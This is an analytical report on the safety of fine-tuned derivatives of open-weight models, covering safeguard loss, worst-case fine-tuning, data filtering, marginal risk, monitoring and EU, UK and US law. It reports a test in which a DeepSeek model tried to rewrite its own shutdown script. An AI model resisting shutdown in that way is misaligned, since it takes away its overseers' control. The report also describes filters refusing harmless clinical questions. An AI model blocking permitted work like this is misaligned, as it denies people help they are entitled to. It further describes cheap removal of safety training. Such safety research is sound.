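The simplest precaution is to add examples of harmful requests and refusals to the training data. Qi and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Alpaca. Fine-tuning without these examples had raised the rate of very harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8%. The rate was 21.8% with 250 safety examples, 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000. At best, the examples prevented a little under half of the increase, and using 1,000 instead of 500 didn't help. *AsFT* found that two methods of this kind worked well only within a narrow range of learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights.

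Another precaution requires no extra examples. Developers often send a chat model instructions to behave safely along with every request. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, recommend leaving these instructions out during fine-tuning and putting them back when people use the model. This significantly reduced the rise in unsafe behaviour in tests with mathematics, medical conversations and general instructions. The method takes little effort, but whoever runs the finished model has to know to put the safety instructions back.

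SafeLoRA, a modified form of LoRA, works on the weights. It takes the difference between a chat model and the raw model from before its chat and safety training:

V = W_chat − W_raw

SafeLoRA treats V as a guide to what the safety training changed. If an adapter's correction, BA, points too far away from V, SafeLoRA moves it closer. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with school mathematics. The model trained with ordinary LoRA got 68.5% of the problems right and gave harmful answers to 6.9% of harmful requests. The most accurate SafeLoRA version cut harmful answers by more than half, to 3.2%, with only a small loss of accuracy, to 67.8%. The safest version reduced harmful answers to 2.5%, but got only 49.7% of the problems right. With Qwen-3-8B and science questions, SafeLoRA made the model less accurate and less safe.

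Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, give theoretical reasons to expect some conflict between safety and capability. The outcome depends partly on how similar the safety examples are to the examples for the new task. Users who haven't reached the theoretical limit may still be able to improve both, and several of the Qwen-3-4B versions did become both safer and better at their task.

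An average safety score can also hide losses. If a model becomes safer on 50 requests and less safe by the same amount on another 50, its average doesn't change, but the second 50 may include the requests its users send. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proposes limiting the share of requests on which safety gets worse. In its experiments, this limit reduced the number of such losses and gave better results on the new task than the usual methods.

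Han and Takahashi propose repairing derivatives that have already been published by adding a small adapter made from the original chat model. This requires no further training. The repair raised the average safety score of the Llama-3.2-1B group by 8.5 points, but the gain disappeared when either of two judges scored alone. The 27-billion-parameter models also became noticeably more likely to refuse harmless requests.

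A user can also leave the weights alone and put a filter in front of the model. Li, Sun and colleagues found that Llama-Guard-3-1B, a small filter model, caught 1,085 of their 1,100 dangerous medical requests. It also blocked 74 of 1,000 harmless clinical questions, including one about treating breathing distress in dying patients. Because the filter is not part of the weights, the next person to download the derivative may not get it.

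## Methods for assessing a model's risk after release

A developer who tests a model before release learns how it behaves in the tested uses. A pass means that the model does no unacceptable harm in those uses. After release, people make derivatives of the model and put them to uses of their own. The original model's pass doesn't establish how any of these derivatives will behave.

A risk assessment's result may no longer apply after the model is changed. The medical derivative UltraMedical, for example, gave unsafe answers far more often than its parent. The result may also no longer apply when the weights are the same but people use the model differently, as when people who opened a chatbot for practical help ended up in a relationship with it.

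### The argument about derivatives

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that the more capable a model is, the fewer people should have unrestricted access to it. Much of their argument concerns derivatives, the altered versions that anyone with the weights can publish and others can alter again. Nobody has to test a derivative before people use it, and the models in use differ more from the tested model with each generation. They conclude that an assessor should ask whether the released model is safe and also whether anyone can still control the whole set of derivatives.

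The paper's main evidence is a group of studies in which researchers undid a model's safety training for a few hundred dollars or less. This is good evidence that safeguards are fragile, but weaker evidence for the paper's broader claim that we can learn little about a model's derivatives by testing the original. In Han and Takahashi's sample, published derivatives were on average only slightly less safe than their parents, although a few differed a lot. A parent's score is therefore a reasonable first guess about a derivative's safety, but it doesn't replace testing the derivative itself.

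Tests of what a model can do probably carry over to later versions better than tests of what it refuses to do, because a little fine-tuning can remove a refusal but rarely adds much knowledge. Toh and Jain propose using tests for dangerous abilities, among other things, to decide how much access people should have, which would make little sense if the results had no bearing on later versions.

### One dangerous file in 3,000

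A short calculation seems to show that a dangerous derivative is almost inevitable. Suppose each derivative has a 0.1% chance of some dangerous property, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n derivatives has it is:

P = 1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

For 3,000 derivatives this gives 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%.

Derivatives of the same model aren't independent, so the chance that at least one is dangerous depends on how they are related as well as on the rate per file. Suppose there are 3,000 derivatives, each with a 0.1% chance of having a dangerous property. If the property comes entirely from a single parent, either all of them have it or none does, and the chance of at least one dangerous file is also 0.1%. If the files belong to 100 families, and each family independently either inherits the property as a whole or doesn't, the chance is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

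People deliberately give models the properties they want, so the likelihood of those properties also cannot be estimated as if they arose by chance. For example, people have published thousands of language models with the safeguards removed. Somebody will almost certainly publish such a version of a popular language model, even if its safeguards would rarely be lost by accident.

The existence of a dangerous file doesn't show how much harm it does, because nobody may be downloading it. For a rough estimate of total harm, assessors can multiply the chance that each file is dangerous by its number of users and the harm a typical user does with it, then add up the results. This method works better for common harms than for extreme ones, because a single user could cause extreme harm if a model really helped them build a weapon.

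The calculation is more useful for planning tests. Han and Takahashi tested 19 derivatives, but an assessor would have to test about 3,000, chosen at random, and find none dangerous to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 is dangerous.

### Worst-case fine-tuning

A developer can privately make and test dangerous derivatives of its own model before release. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight language models it released in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained versions that no longer refused requests, and versions meant to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity.

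Fine-tuning a released model before testing it can reveal knowledge that its refusals hide. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored higher than human experts, who score about 20%.

The fine-tuned model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It beat o3, a hosted model from OpenAI, on only one of OpenAI's four biology tests, and by one point. On four outside tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average.

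In cybersecurity, the extra training made hardly any difference. The original model had never refused those tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove. Most of the model's failures came from general weaknesses, such as stopping too soon or managing its time poorly. Without hints, neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss completed any of the simulated network attacks.

OpenAI compared these results with its High capability threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it can give beginners meaningful help in creating a known threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned versions stayed below the threshold. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

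"Worst case" here means the worst that one team could produce with the examples and software it had in 2025. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more varied examples, better supporting tools or further training on the material they had filtered out might have made the model more capable. Since nobody can recall the weights, someone could try these changes years later with better methods.

The study also covered only two kinds of severe harm. It wasn't designed to find emotional dependency, demeaning pictures or a threat to one person's privacy. A developer can fine-tune a model only for dangers it has thought of, and it may miss some, as the makers of the drug-discovery model did.

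Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of the most downloaded 2025 model from each of ten organisations, plus several image and video models, and found a test of harmful modifications only for gpt-oss. The survey covers models released up to October 2025, and other developers may have run tests without publishing them. Testing is difficult partly because people can alter a model in many ways, and a safeguard that survives one kind of alteration may fail against another. Trying them all would be impractical, and researchers haven't agreed on which ones matter most.

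### Removing hazardous training data

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that a derivative has less to build on. This is a precaution, not an assessment method, but developers can measure its effect by training one version of the model with the material and one without.

Moonshot, a Chinese company, made this comparison for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026. The company removed material related to cyberattacks, then tested how often the model could exploit real software flaws. All the scores below are from Moonshot's own test, as reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

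| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that K3.1 Pro failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they reduced its gain over K3, which would otherwise have been 57 points, by only about a sixth. This is probably because breaking into software takes many of the same skills as writing and repairing it, and Moonshot wanted a good programming model. Casper and colleagues cite hacking as a case where it is still unclear whether filtering can remove the dangerous ability without removing the useful one.

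The 81% score also applies only to the released weights. An assessor of derivatives would most want to know how much of the lost ability someone could restore by training the model on hacking material again. To measure this, Moonshot would have to combine data removal with worst-case fine-tuning and publish both scores.

Filtering seems to work better in biology. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which removing material on a whole scientific field greatly reduced what a model knew about biological threats, and later fine-tuning did not easily restore that knowledge. Filtering out niche topics, or tendencies such as toxic language, has given less durable results. One team filtered its data with less than 1% of the computation used to train the model, but also removed many harmless documents.

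The gpt-oss study found no such benefit. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets, yet the model did about as well in biology as would be expected from o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. This is weak evidence against filtering, because the remaining half may have contained much of the same information.

A model can also look up information it was not trained on. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model trained without material on biological threats could still answer questions about them when researchers gave it a text containing the answers. A derivative connected to a search engine might find such a text itself, and most people who build agents give them web access. An assessor who tests only what the model learned in training would miss this.

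### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the danger that a release adds to what people can already do with existing tools:

Marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out this approach for open-weight models. The approach helps assessors avoid attributing risk to a model for information that anyone could find with a search engine. If a hundred websites already explain how to do something harmful, a model that explains it may add very little risk.

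By this standard, Moonshot's cuts achieved more than the 9.5-point loss suggests. K3.1 Pro scored slightly below DeepSeek's model, but without the cuts it would have scored above it and given hackers something better than they could already download. Constantin reports that the cuts were meant to prevent this, but the comparison relies on Moonshot's own test of a competitor's product.

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. It found that on most tests another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level. Wallace and colleagues compared fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss with rival models not fine-tuned for the tests, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. They had reason to err on the side of caution, but a fair estimate would require worst-case fine-tuning of every model in the comparison.

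DeepSeek has since adopted a similar standard. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a policy, published on 3 December, of approving each model separately for hosted use and for download. Before releasing a model's weights, the company will compare the model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading hosted ones.

How much risk a released model adds can depend on which model it is compared with. The British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart at NIST, the US standards agency, tested Kimi K3 together in 2026. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models for such work reached step 28.5. On a test of exploiting software flaws, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, scored 24%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*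 calls this a new benchmark for open-weight models. K3 therefore added some capability compared with another open-weight model, but seemingly none compared with the best hosted model.

TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the agencies tested the hosted American models with their system safeguards turned off. The public gets those models with the safeguards on, whereas K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. K3 could therefore be more useful to an ordinary criminal, even though it is less capable.

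Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of releases could gradually reach a dangerous level, even if each adds only a little risk to the one before. If every new model were 5% more capable than the best existing one, 15 releases would more than double the starting capability (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.1), yet each developer could truthfully report a small marginal risk. They recommend that developers also consider absolute risk, meaning the total danger from the model regardless of what else is available. A fixed limit on absolute risk would eventually stop the series, but it could also block a developer from releasing a model no more dangerous than one people already have.

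Marginal risk also depends on who bears it. When a repository already has thousands of adapters that depict real people, one more adds almost nothing to what its users can do in general. But if it is the first to depict a particular woman, it greatly increases the risk to her. An assessor who calculates only the total risk to society would miss that increase.

### Watching what people do

No list of tests can include uses that nobody has thought of, so assessors also have to observe how people use the model. A developer can begin before it publishes the weights, by giving access to a small group or by offering fine-tuning as a service. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer using the service as a trial would usually not want to restrict what customers train on, because it would then learn less about how they might misuse the weights. After the trial, the developer could strengthen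 the model or cancel the release. None of the documentation they surveyed described such a staged release. However, someone planning serious abuse can avoid observation by waiting to download the weights.

After an open release, the developer sees mostly the modified versions that people choose to publish, and even those are hard to find. Some methods compare two models' weights to tell whether one descends from the other. Mapping a site the size of Hugging Face this way would take millions of comparisons, and these methods don't yet work well on merged models. Developers can also add a watermark, a hidden feature that identifies the model, but fine-tuning, merging or compression can make current watermarks undetectable.

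A repository is better placed, because it has the files and can remove them. It could also test files automatically, as AI Forensics' prototype does with image-editing apps, though Casper and colleagues say that testing thousands of models at a reasonable cost is an unsolved problem. It could start with the few accounts that redistribute most of the copies. It would still have to decide what to look for, and Stokel-Walker found Hugging Face inconsistent about this.

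Outside researchers can look for problems that the developer and the repository's operators have missed. But Casper and colleagues report that some major developers of open-weight models don't consistently protect good-faith testers from legal action, and that some use contract terms or technical barriers to obstruct tests of their safeguards. These obstacles might reasonably lead a researcher at a small university to study another model.

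### Whose reports get attention

Monitoring produces more reports than anyone can investigate. The OECD's incident monitor, which defines incidents broadly, recorded about 20 AI incidents and hazards a month in 2018 and more than 500 a month by late 2023. Some of the rise must reflect greater press interest in AI, but whoever handles the reports still has to choose which ones to investigate.

Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, simulated this choice. Reports came from ordinary users (25 a month on average), organised public testing (12) and experts (5), and the supervisor had the capacity to handle about half the work. The researchers compared four rules: taking reports in order of arrival, choosing at random, taking the highest-priority reports first, and balancing priority against variety.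 Each report had a priority score:

p = ln(1 + a × d)

Here a is how easily someone could encounter or exploit the problem, from 0 to 1, and d is the damage it could do. If a user reports a common problem with a = 0.7 and d = 100, and an expert reports an obscure one with a = 0.3 and d = 500, the scores are about 4.3 and 5.0, so the expert's report ranks higher. These example values are close to the typical settings in the simulation.

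The priority rule directed the supervisor to more severe problems. The reports handled under it had an average potential damage of 559, compared with 181 when the supervisor took reports in order. It also shifted attention somewhat towards experts and organised testers. The researchers then let people respond to how the supervisor treated them. Groups sent fewer reports the next month if fewer had been handled than they expected, and more if more had been handled. Over time, reports from experts increased and the others declined. Security problems became rarer, but problems with content moderation and users' everyday experience came back.

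These results illustrate a mechanism and don't measure how real supervisors behave. The researchers decided that experts' reports would usually concern greater damage, and that privacy would make up 30% of users' reports and none of the experts'. Given those settings, it isn't surprising that a rule based on damage favours experts. The researchers also applied the rules to 152,296 real ChatGPT conversations that contained toxic content, using an automatic toxicity score to estimate damage. The priority rule again selected the more severe cases. But the conversations weren't reports from users, testers and experts, so this check couldn't show whether favouring one group discourages the others.

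The mechanism is still plausible, and it matters for derivatives because different people notice different harms. A security specialist may report a language model that helps with hacking. A woman who finds an adapter trained on her face is more likely to report that, but a scoring rule may treat it as minor because it threatens one person. If nobody answers, she has little reason to report the next one. A supervisor could reduce this problem by reserving some of its time for public reports, whatever their scores. Cebrian and colleagues' fourth rule only partly does this. It covers more than priority alone but can still pass over what ordinary users report.

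### The model, the system or the population

These methods reflect a disagreement about what to assess. Assessors usually choose the model as its developer supplies it. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), for example, introduces an index that combines five tests of whether models refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones. One test checks whether models still refuse when users try common tricks. Such tests are fairly inexpensive to run, and others can repeat them and compare models on the same scale. Developers can also use them when deciding whether to release a model, before there are any users or derivatives to study. Worst-case fine-tuning keeps these advantages and adds some information about what the model could become.

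Others would assess the deployed system, which includes the filters, instructions, connected tools and people around a model. *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) notes that standard tests only partly show how models perform in real settings, and that some experts therefore want to assess particular applications.

ChinaTechNews describes a Concordia AI test in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of trials without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them. The 12% figure is relevant to customers of a service with the guardrails on, but 40% is a better guide for people who download the weights, since they don't get those guardrails.

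Assessing the system is the best choice for a hospital that wants to use a medical derivative, because the assessment can include the questions staff actually ask and how they check the answers. It would also be the best way to discover whether a filter blocks legitimate questions about care for dying patients. However, the result may not apply to another hospital, and it is little help to a developer whose model will end up in thousands of systems. Eiras and colleagues add that researchers have limited insight into how industry uses AI, so the systems that outsiders can study may not be typical.

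Toh and Jain would assess the population of derivatives. Of the three approaches, only this one can show how often safeguards disappear, how a fault spreads through successive derivatives, or whether many people are using the dangerous versions. It also suits harms that no single model explains, such as the growing number of women whose faces are reproduced by adapters available online. However, the population changes every day, and assessors cannot examine private copies. It is also unclear who would pay, since a developer can assess its own model and a hospital its own system, but nobody owns all the derivatives.

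The three approaches inform different decisions, so they conflict less than they seem to. A developer considering a release can't sample derivatives that don't exist yet, while a repository that already hosts thousands of them has little use for another test of the original model. The approaches compete mainly for money and attention, and most of the effort so far has gone into testing original models.

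A useful study of the population of modified models could be fairly modest. A random sample of files would consist mostly of models that hardly anyone uses. A sample weighted by downloads would better reflect what people are exposed to, but it would rarely include an adapter that reproduces a private person's likeness if only six classmates had downloaded it. An assessor would probably need both samples, as well as a search for the harms that victims report.

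## How the law assigns responsibility for repurposed models

Nobody owns all the derivatives of a model, so the law has to decide who is responsible for each one. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, puts most of its duties on providers, the people or organisations that develop an AI model or system, or have one developed, and supply it under their own name. The Act has different rules for models and systems. A system is a usable product, such as a chatbot or a recruiting tool, and usually contains a model. Other laws deal only with sexual images of real people, and apply to people who make the images, publish them or supply the tools.

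### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of that part of the Act, defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider specifies in the instructions, advertising and technical documents, including the context and conditions of use. If the provider describes the purpose vaguely, fewer uses clearly depart from it.

Reasonably foreseeable misuse is a use outside the intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems. It doesn't have to be malicious, so it can include accidental repurposing. A use can become foreseeable over time. For example, since the drug-discovery experiment of 2022, the developer of a similar program could hardly claim that using it to design poisons was unforeseeable.

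Foreseeable misuse matters most for high-risk systems, because Article 9 requires their providers to assess its risks as well as those of the intended use. High-risk systems are those for listed purposes in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement, plus some systems in products that already need outside safety checks (Schnurr, 2026, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*). An adapter for drawing anime characters isn't high-risk, and neither is a general chat model.

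### Becoming the provider by changing the purpose

Someone who changes another company's system can become its provider. The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways this can happen with high-risk systems: putting one's name on one, substantially modifying it, or changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

A substantial modification is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect whether the system meets those requirements, or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also starts using it to decide on promotions and adds a feature that analyses video recordings, this is probably a substantial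 modification. It is less clear whether it would be one if the retailer only retrained the system on the past year's applications, or adjusted the scoring through the vendor's settings.

The definition relies on comparing the system with an assessed original. General-purpose systems usually have no assessed original, so the change of purpose matters instead. Suppose a company builds a tool that sends CVs to a licensed chatbot and returns a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though nobody has altered the chatbot's weights. The rule handles this kind of deliberate repurposing well.

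Responsibility is harder to assign when repurposing is gradual. In another of Schnurr's examples, a company gives all its employees a general assistant, and people in the personnel department start using it to summarise and compare CVs. Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers of high-risk systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the series in which the paper appeared, and might well prefer a high threshold. Even so, a low threshold could make a company responsible for a use its managers don't know about. The risk of a high threshold is that an unassessed tool could influence who gets a job.

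The rule also assumes that somebody changes the purpose. An AI agent with access to a company's files might contribute to a hiring decision even though nobody assigned it that task. Schnurr also describes a hospital where one system estimates the risk of an operation and another uses this estimate to decide when to alert the nurses. A routine update to the estimates could make the alerts less reliable without being a substantial modification of either system.

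When someone else becomes the provider of a system, the original provider loses that role for that system but must give the new provider documentation, an explanation of known limitations and technical access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that others are not to turn its system into a high-risk one. A developer of a general chatbot has an obvious reason to say this in its terms, which would leave the new provider with much less help in assessing the system.

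These rules on high-risk systems do not apply yet, because the EU postponed them in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The table combines the regulation's dates with those that EUbusiness gives for general-purpose models.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on newly released general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
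| 2 December 2026 | The ban on undressing tools |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties on general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

### General-purpose models and open-source licences

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rough test, under which a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

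Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose AI model must document how it trained and tested the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. They lose this exemption if the model poses systemic risk, a category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

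Publishing the weights isn't enough to make a model open source in this sense. The European Commission excludes licences that allow only non-commercial use or require large companies to get a separate licence. It does accept proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously threaten safety or fundamental rights. Anyone who modifies an open-source model must generally be able to redistribute it on different terms, though the original developer may insist on the same or comparable terms. Someone who modifies a model can therefore legally drop a list of prohibited uses from its licence, unless the original developer required them to keep it.

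The guidelines also state that when a developer uploads a model to a repository, the developer is the model's provider, not the repository. Hugging Face and Civitai therefore don't take on a provider's duties for models that others upload, though they may still have duties under laws on online platforms.

### The one-third guideline

The Act does not settle who must comply when someone modifies a general-purpose model, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an article by a law firm, points out. The Commission's answer is that the modifier becomes the provider of a new model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough indicator, it uses the amount of computation. The modifier becomes a provider if:

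training computation for the change > ⅓ × training computation for the original model

Take an invented base model with 8 billion weights that took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. One third of this is 10²⁴. A hobbyist fine-tunes the model on 10 million tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight per token, so the change takes:

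6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations

This is about one two-millionth of the threshold. To reach it, the hobbyist would need to train on about 21 trillion tokens instead of 10 million. Repackaging the model would involve no training.

Someone who doesn't know and can't estimate how much computation was used to train the original model uses a substitute threshold. For a model without systemic risk, this is a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²². The hobbyist would still be about 70,000 times below it. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and says it is mainly intended for the future.

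A modifier who crosses the threshold usually has to document only the change and the new training data. But if the original model poses systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the duties that apply to such models.

The threshold spares hobbyists a lot of paperwork. Requiring everyone who publishes a fine-tuned model to write technical documentation for the authorities would do little for safety. But computation measures how much training someone did rather than how much danger it caused, and a little ordinary fine-tuning can be enough to weaken a model's safeguards.

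It isn't entirely clear whether someone who makes a small change that removes the safeguards from one of the most capable models becomes a provider. The broader test includes a significant change in systemic risk, which could cover such a modification however little computation it took. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, when they cross the one-third threshold. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle how to interpret the law.

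### Who answers for the derivative

The hobbyist in the example isn't the provider of a new general-purpose model. The original developer remains the provider of the original model, but the guidelines count later changes as part of that model's lifecycle only if the developer made them or had them made. If the derivative just stays on a repository, the Act doesn't require anyone to test it.

Someone who turns a derivative model into a product becomes responsible for it. A shop that offers the derivative as a customer chatbot can be the provider of that system, and a company that sells it as a recruiting tool will have to meet the duties for high-risk systems from December 2027. Supplying a model or system counts as making it available on the market only if it is done in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Someone who uploads an adapter for fun is probably outside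 this definition. It is less clear when a Civitai user who collects tips and bounties has started a commercial activity.

The law may treat fine-tuning through a provider's own service differently. The European Commission suggests that control over the weights may be important in deciding who made the modification. If a customer fine-tunes a model on OpenAI's machines and OpenAI keeps the weights, there is a good argument that OpenAI is still responsible for the result.

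Developers of models with systemic risk must also consider risks beyond those of the version they release. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, they must test their models against deliberate attacks, and assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from the models' use. The guidelines justify the one-third threshold partly on the grounds that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the risk. This implies that the provider can often foresee the effects of smaller modifications. On that reading, the developer of a very capable open-weight model should consider what people could do with cheap fine-tuning, much as OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

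But a systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and have a significant impact on the EU market. An adapter that generates one woman's face doesn't need those capabilities, and the harm to her is unlikely to affect the market, so she has to rely on other laws.

### Laws on sexual images and the tools that make them

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a real person without consent, including realistic fakes. Platforms that host users' content must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. They had until 19 May 2026 to set up a procedure for these requests, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty.

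This law applies regardless of which model produced the picture or whether anyone had modified that model. However, it does not prohibit making a picture and keeping it, or supplying the tool. The woman could demand the removal of a fake nude picture of her, but she probably couldn't use the same procedure against the adapter, because it is a file of numbers and not an image.

England and Wales also punish people for making sexual deepfakes without consent. Sharing one without consent has been an offence since January 2024. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added offences of creating an intimate deepfake of an adult and of asking someone else to create one, which took effect in February 2026. These offences apply even if the image is never published, but the police can enforce them only if they find out about it.

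The British government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, proposed to make it an offence to possess, create or distribute AI tools designed to generate child sexual abuse material. In December 2025 ministers said they would also ban AI tools that make people in images appear undressed. Offences of this kind suit derivative models because they can cover an adapter made for abuse without making the underlying general model illegal.

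Since 2 December 2026, the EU's Digital Omnibus has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. A provider breaks the ban by supplying a system intended to make such material. A provider also breaks it by supplying a system that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards if the system's design makes such output foreseeable and reproducible "without requiring significant technical modification".

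Undressing apps are clearly covered. Some general image editors probably are too, since most of the editors AI Forensics tested complied with a plain request to undress someone.

How the law treats open-weight image models depends on what counts as a significant technical modification. A user can add someone else's adapter in seconds, which suggests that the change is minor, but the adapter may give the model a new ability. If regulators treat adding an adapter as minor, the developer of the base model will need safeguards against foreseeable adapters, and these safeguards are hard to build into weights that anyone can alter. If regulators treat it as significant, the developer will have a strong defence. The adapter's maker might also escape the ban, because an adapter isn't obviously an AI system and the maker may not be acting commercially.

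When someone reports misuse, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for the system. In the European Union, what is reasonable depends partly on how the provider released the system, for example as open source. This is sensible, but it means victims may get less help with an open-weight model than with a hosted one.

The ban also covers fewer kinds of pictures than the public argument about Grok did. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, an announcement on the site of the EU's diplomatic service, describes the ban as covering nude images of real people and edits that remove clothes to reveal intimate parts. The ban allows realistic pictures of partly undressed people if their intimate parts stay covered, so it would probably have allowed many of Grok's bikini pictures. It also doesn't cover cartoonish pictures of adults.

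The ban applies to people who use such systems for the prohibited purpose, but the Act's definition of a user, or "deployer", excludes personal, non-professional activity. Criminal law therefore governs cases such as a man making fake nudes of a colleague at home. The regulation allows prosecution in these cases, including under national laws covered by a 2024 directive on violence against women.

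### Does the AI Act assume a straight path?

In 2025, Stilinovic and colleagues argued that creative communities pose risks that policymakers had not yet acknowledged in new AI rules. According to a University of Sydney summary, they criticise laws such as the AI Act for concentrating on known risks from intended uses. They also say these laws tend to assume a straight path from development to deployment, even though users may keep changing the technology afterwards.

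The Act's treatment of foreseeable misuse shows that this criticism is too broad. Providers of high-risk systems must consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses, and the ban on undressing tools requires providers to anticipate misuse even of general systems. The rules on systemic risk aren't linear either, since the guidelines call for providers to assess and reduce such risks throughout a model's lifecycle, including after release.

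But the criticism holds for small models and unpaid makers, which are common in the community the researchers studied. A hobbyist who fine-tunes an image model will fall far below the one-third threshold and may not be acting commercially. The original developer may have no duty to consider the result, and foreseeable misuse doesn't cover a use that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

The law can also change. Grok began producing sexualised images in large numbers in late December 2025, the EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the new ban took effect that December. The process took less than a year, which is fast for legislation but far too slow for people whose pictures are already circulating.

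### What the climate comparison would require

The researchers propose treating AI risk more like climate change, a problem that comes from many sources and has to be managed as it develops. In Route Fifty, they draw three lessons from climate policy: combine public oversight with self-regulation and transparency from companies, cooperate internationally, and expect people to keep experimenting when writing rules.

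The comparison fits in one important way, because thousands of people can each add a little to a problem that no single developer controls, and the effects can cross borders. This would justify monitoring the whole population of derivatives. Repositories would then have to report uploads, downloads and removals using common definitions, much as countries report emissions. Otherwise the totals would differ as widely as the existing counts of uncensored language models do.

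A common limit on derivative models would be much harder to set than one on carbon emissions. A tonne of carbon dioxide causes about the same warming wherever it comes from, so governments can add up emissions and trade allowances. The harm from derivative models has no common unit, so removing a thousand harmless adapters doesn't make up for publishing one that generates fake nude images of a classmate.

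Acting near the source is the more useful idea to borrow. Taxing fuel at the refinery is easier than inspecting every car, and a few base models and redistributors likewise supply a large share of derivatives. Governments could require developers of popular image models to filter their training data and test likely modifications, and require repositories to look for adapters that depict real people. This would burden harmless users, as a fuel tax does. Some people might dislike the filtered models and keep using older ones, as many did when Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.

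After Civitai's ban, some removed files reappeared on another site. Preventing this would also take international cooperation, because repositories in different countries would need a shared way to recognise removed files. They would also need an appeals process for satire and other legitimate uses. People could still exchange files privately.

Climate policy is least helpful as a guide to how quickly to respond, because its targets cover years or decades and a deepfake victim needs someone to act within hours. Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, also draw on climate change, along with finance, complex systems and cybersecurity. Cybersecurity seems the better guide for a single dangerous file, because it already has routines for reporting a fault, warning the people affected and checking whether a repair worked.
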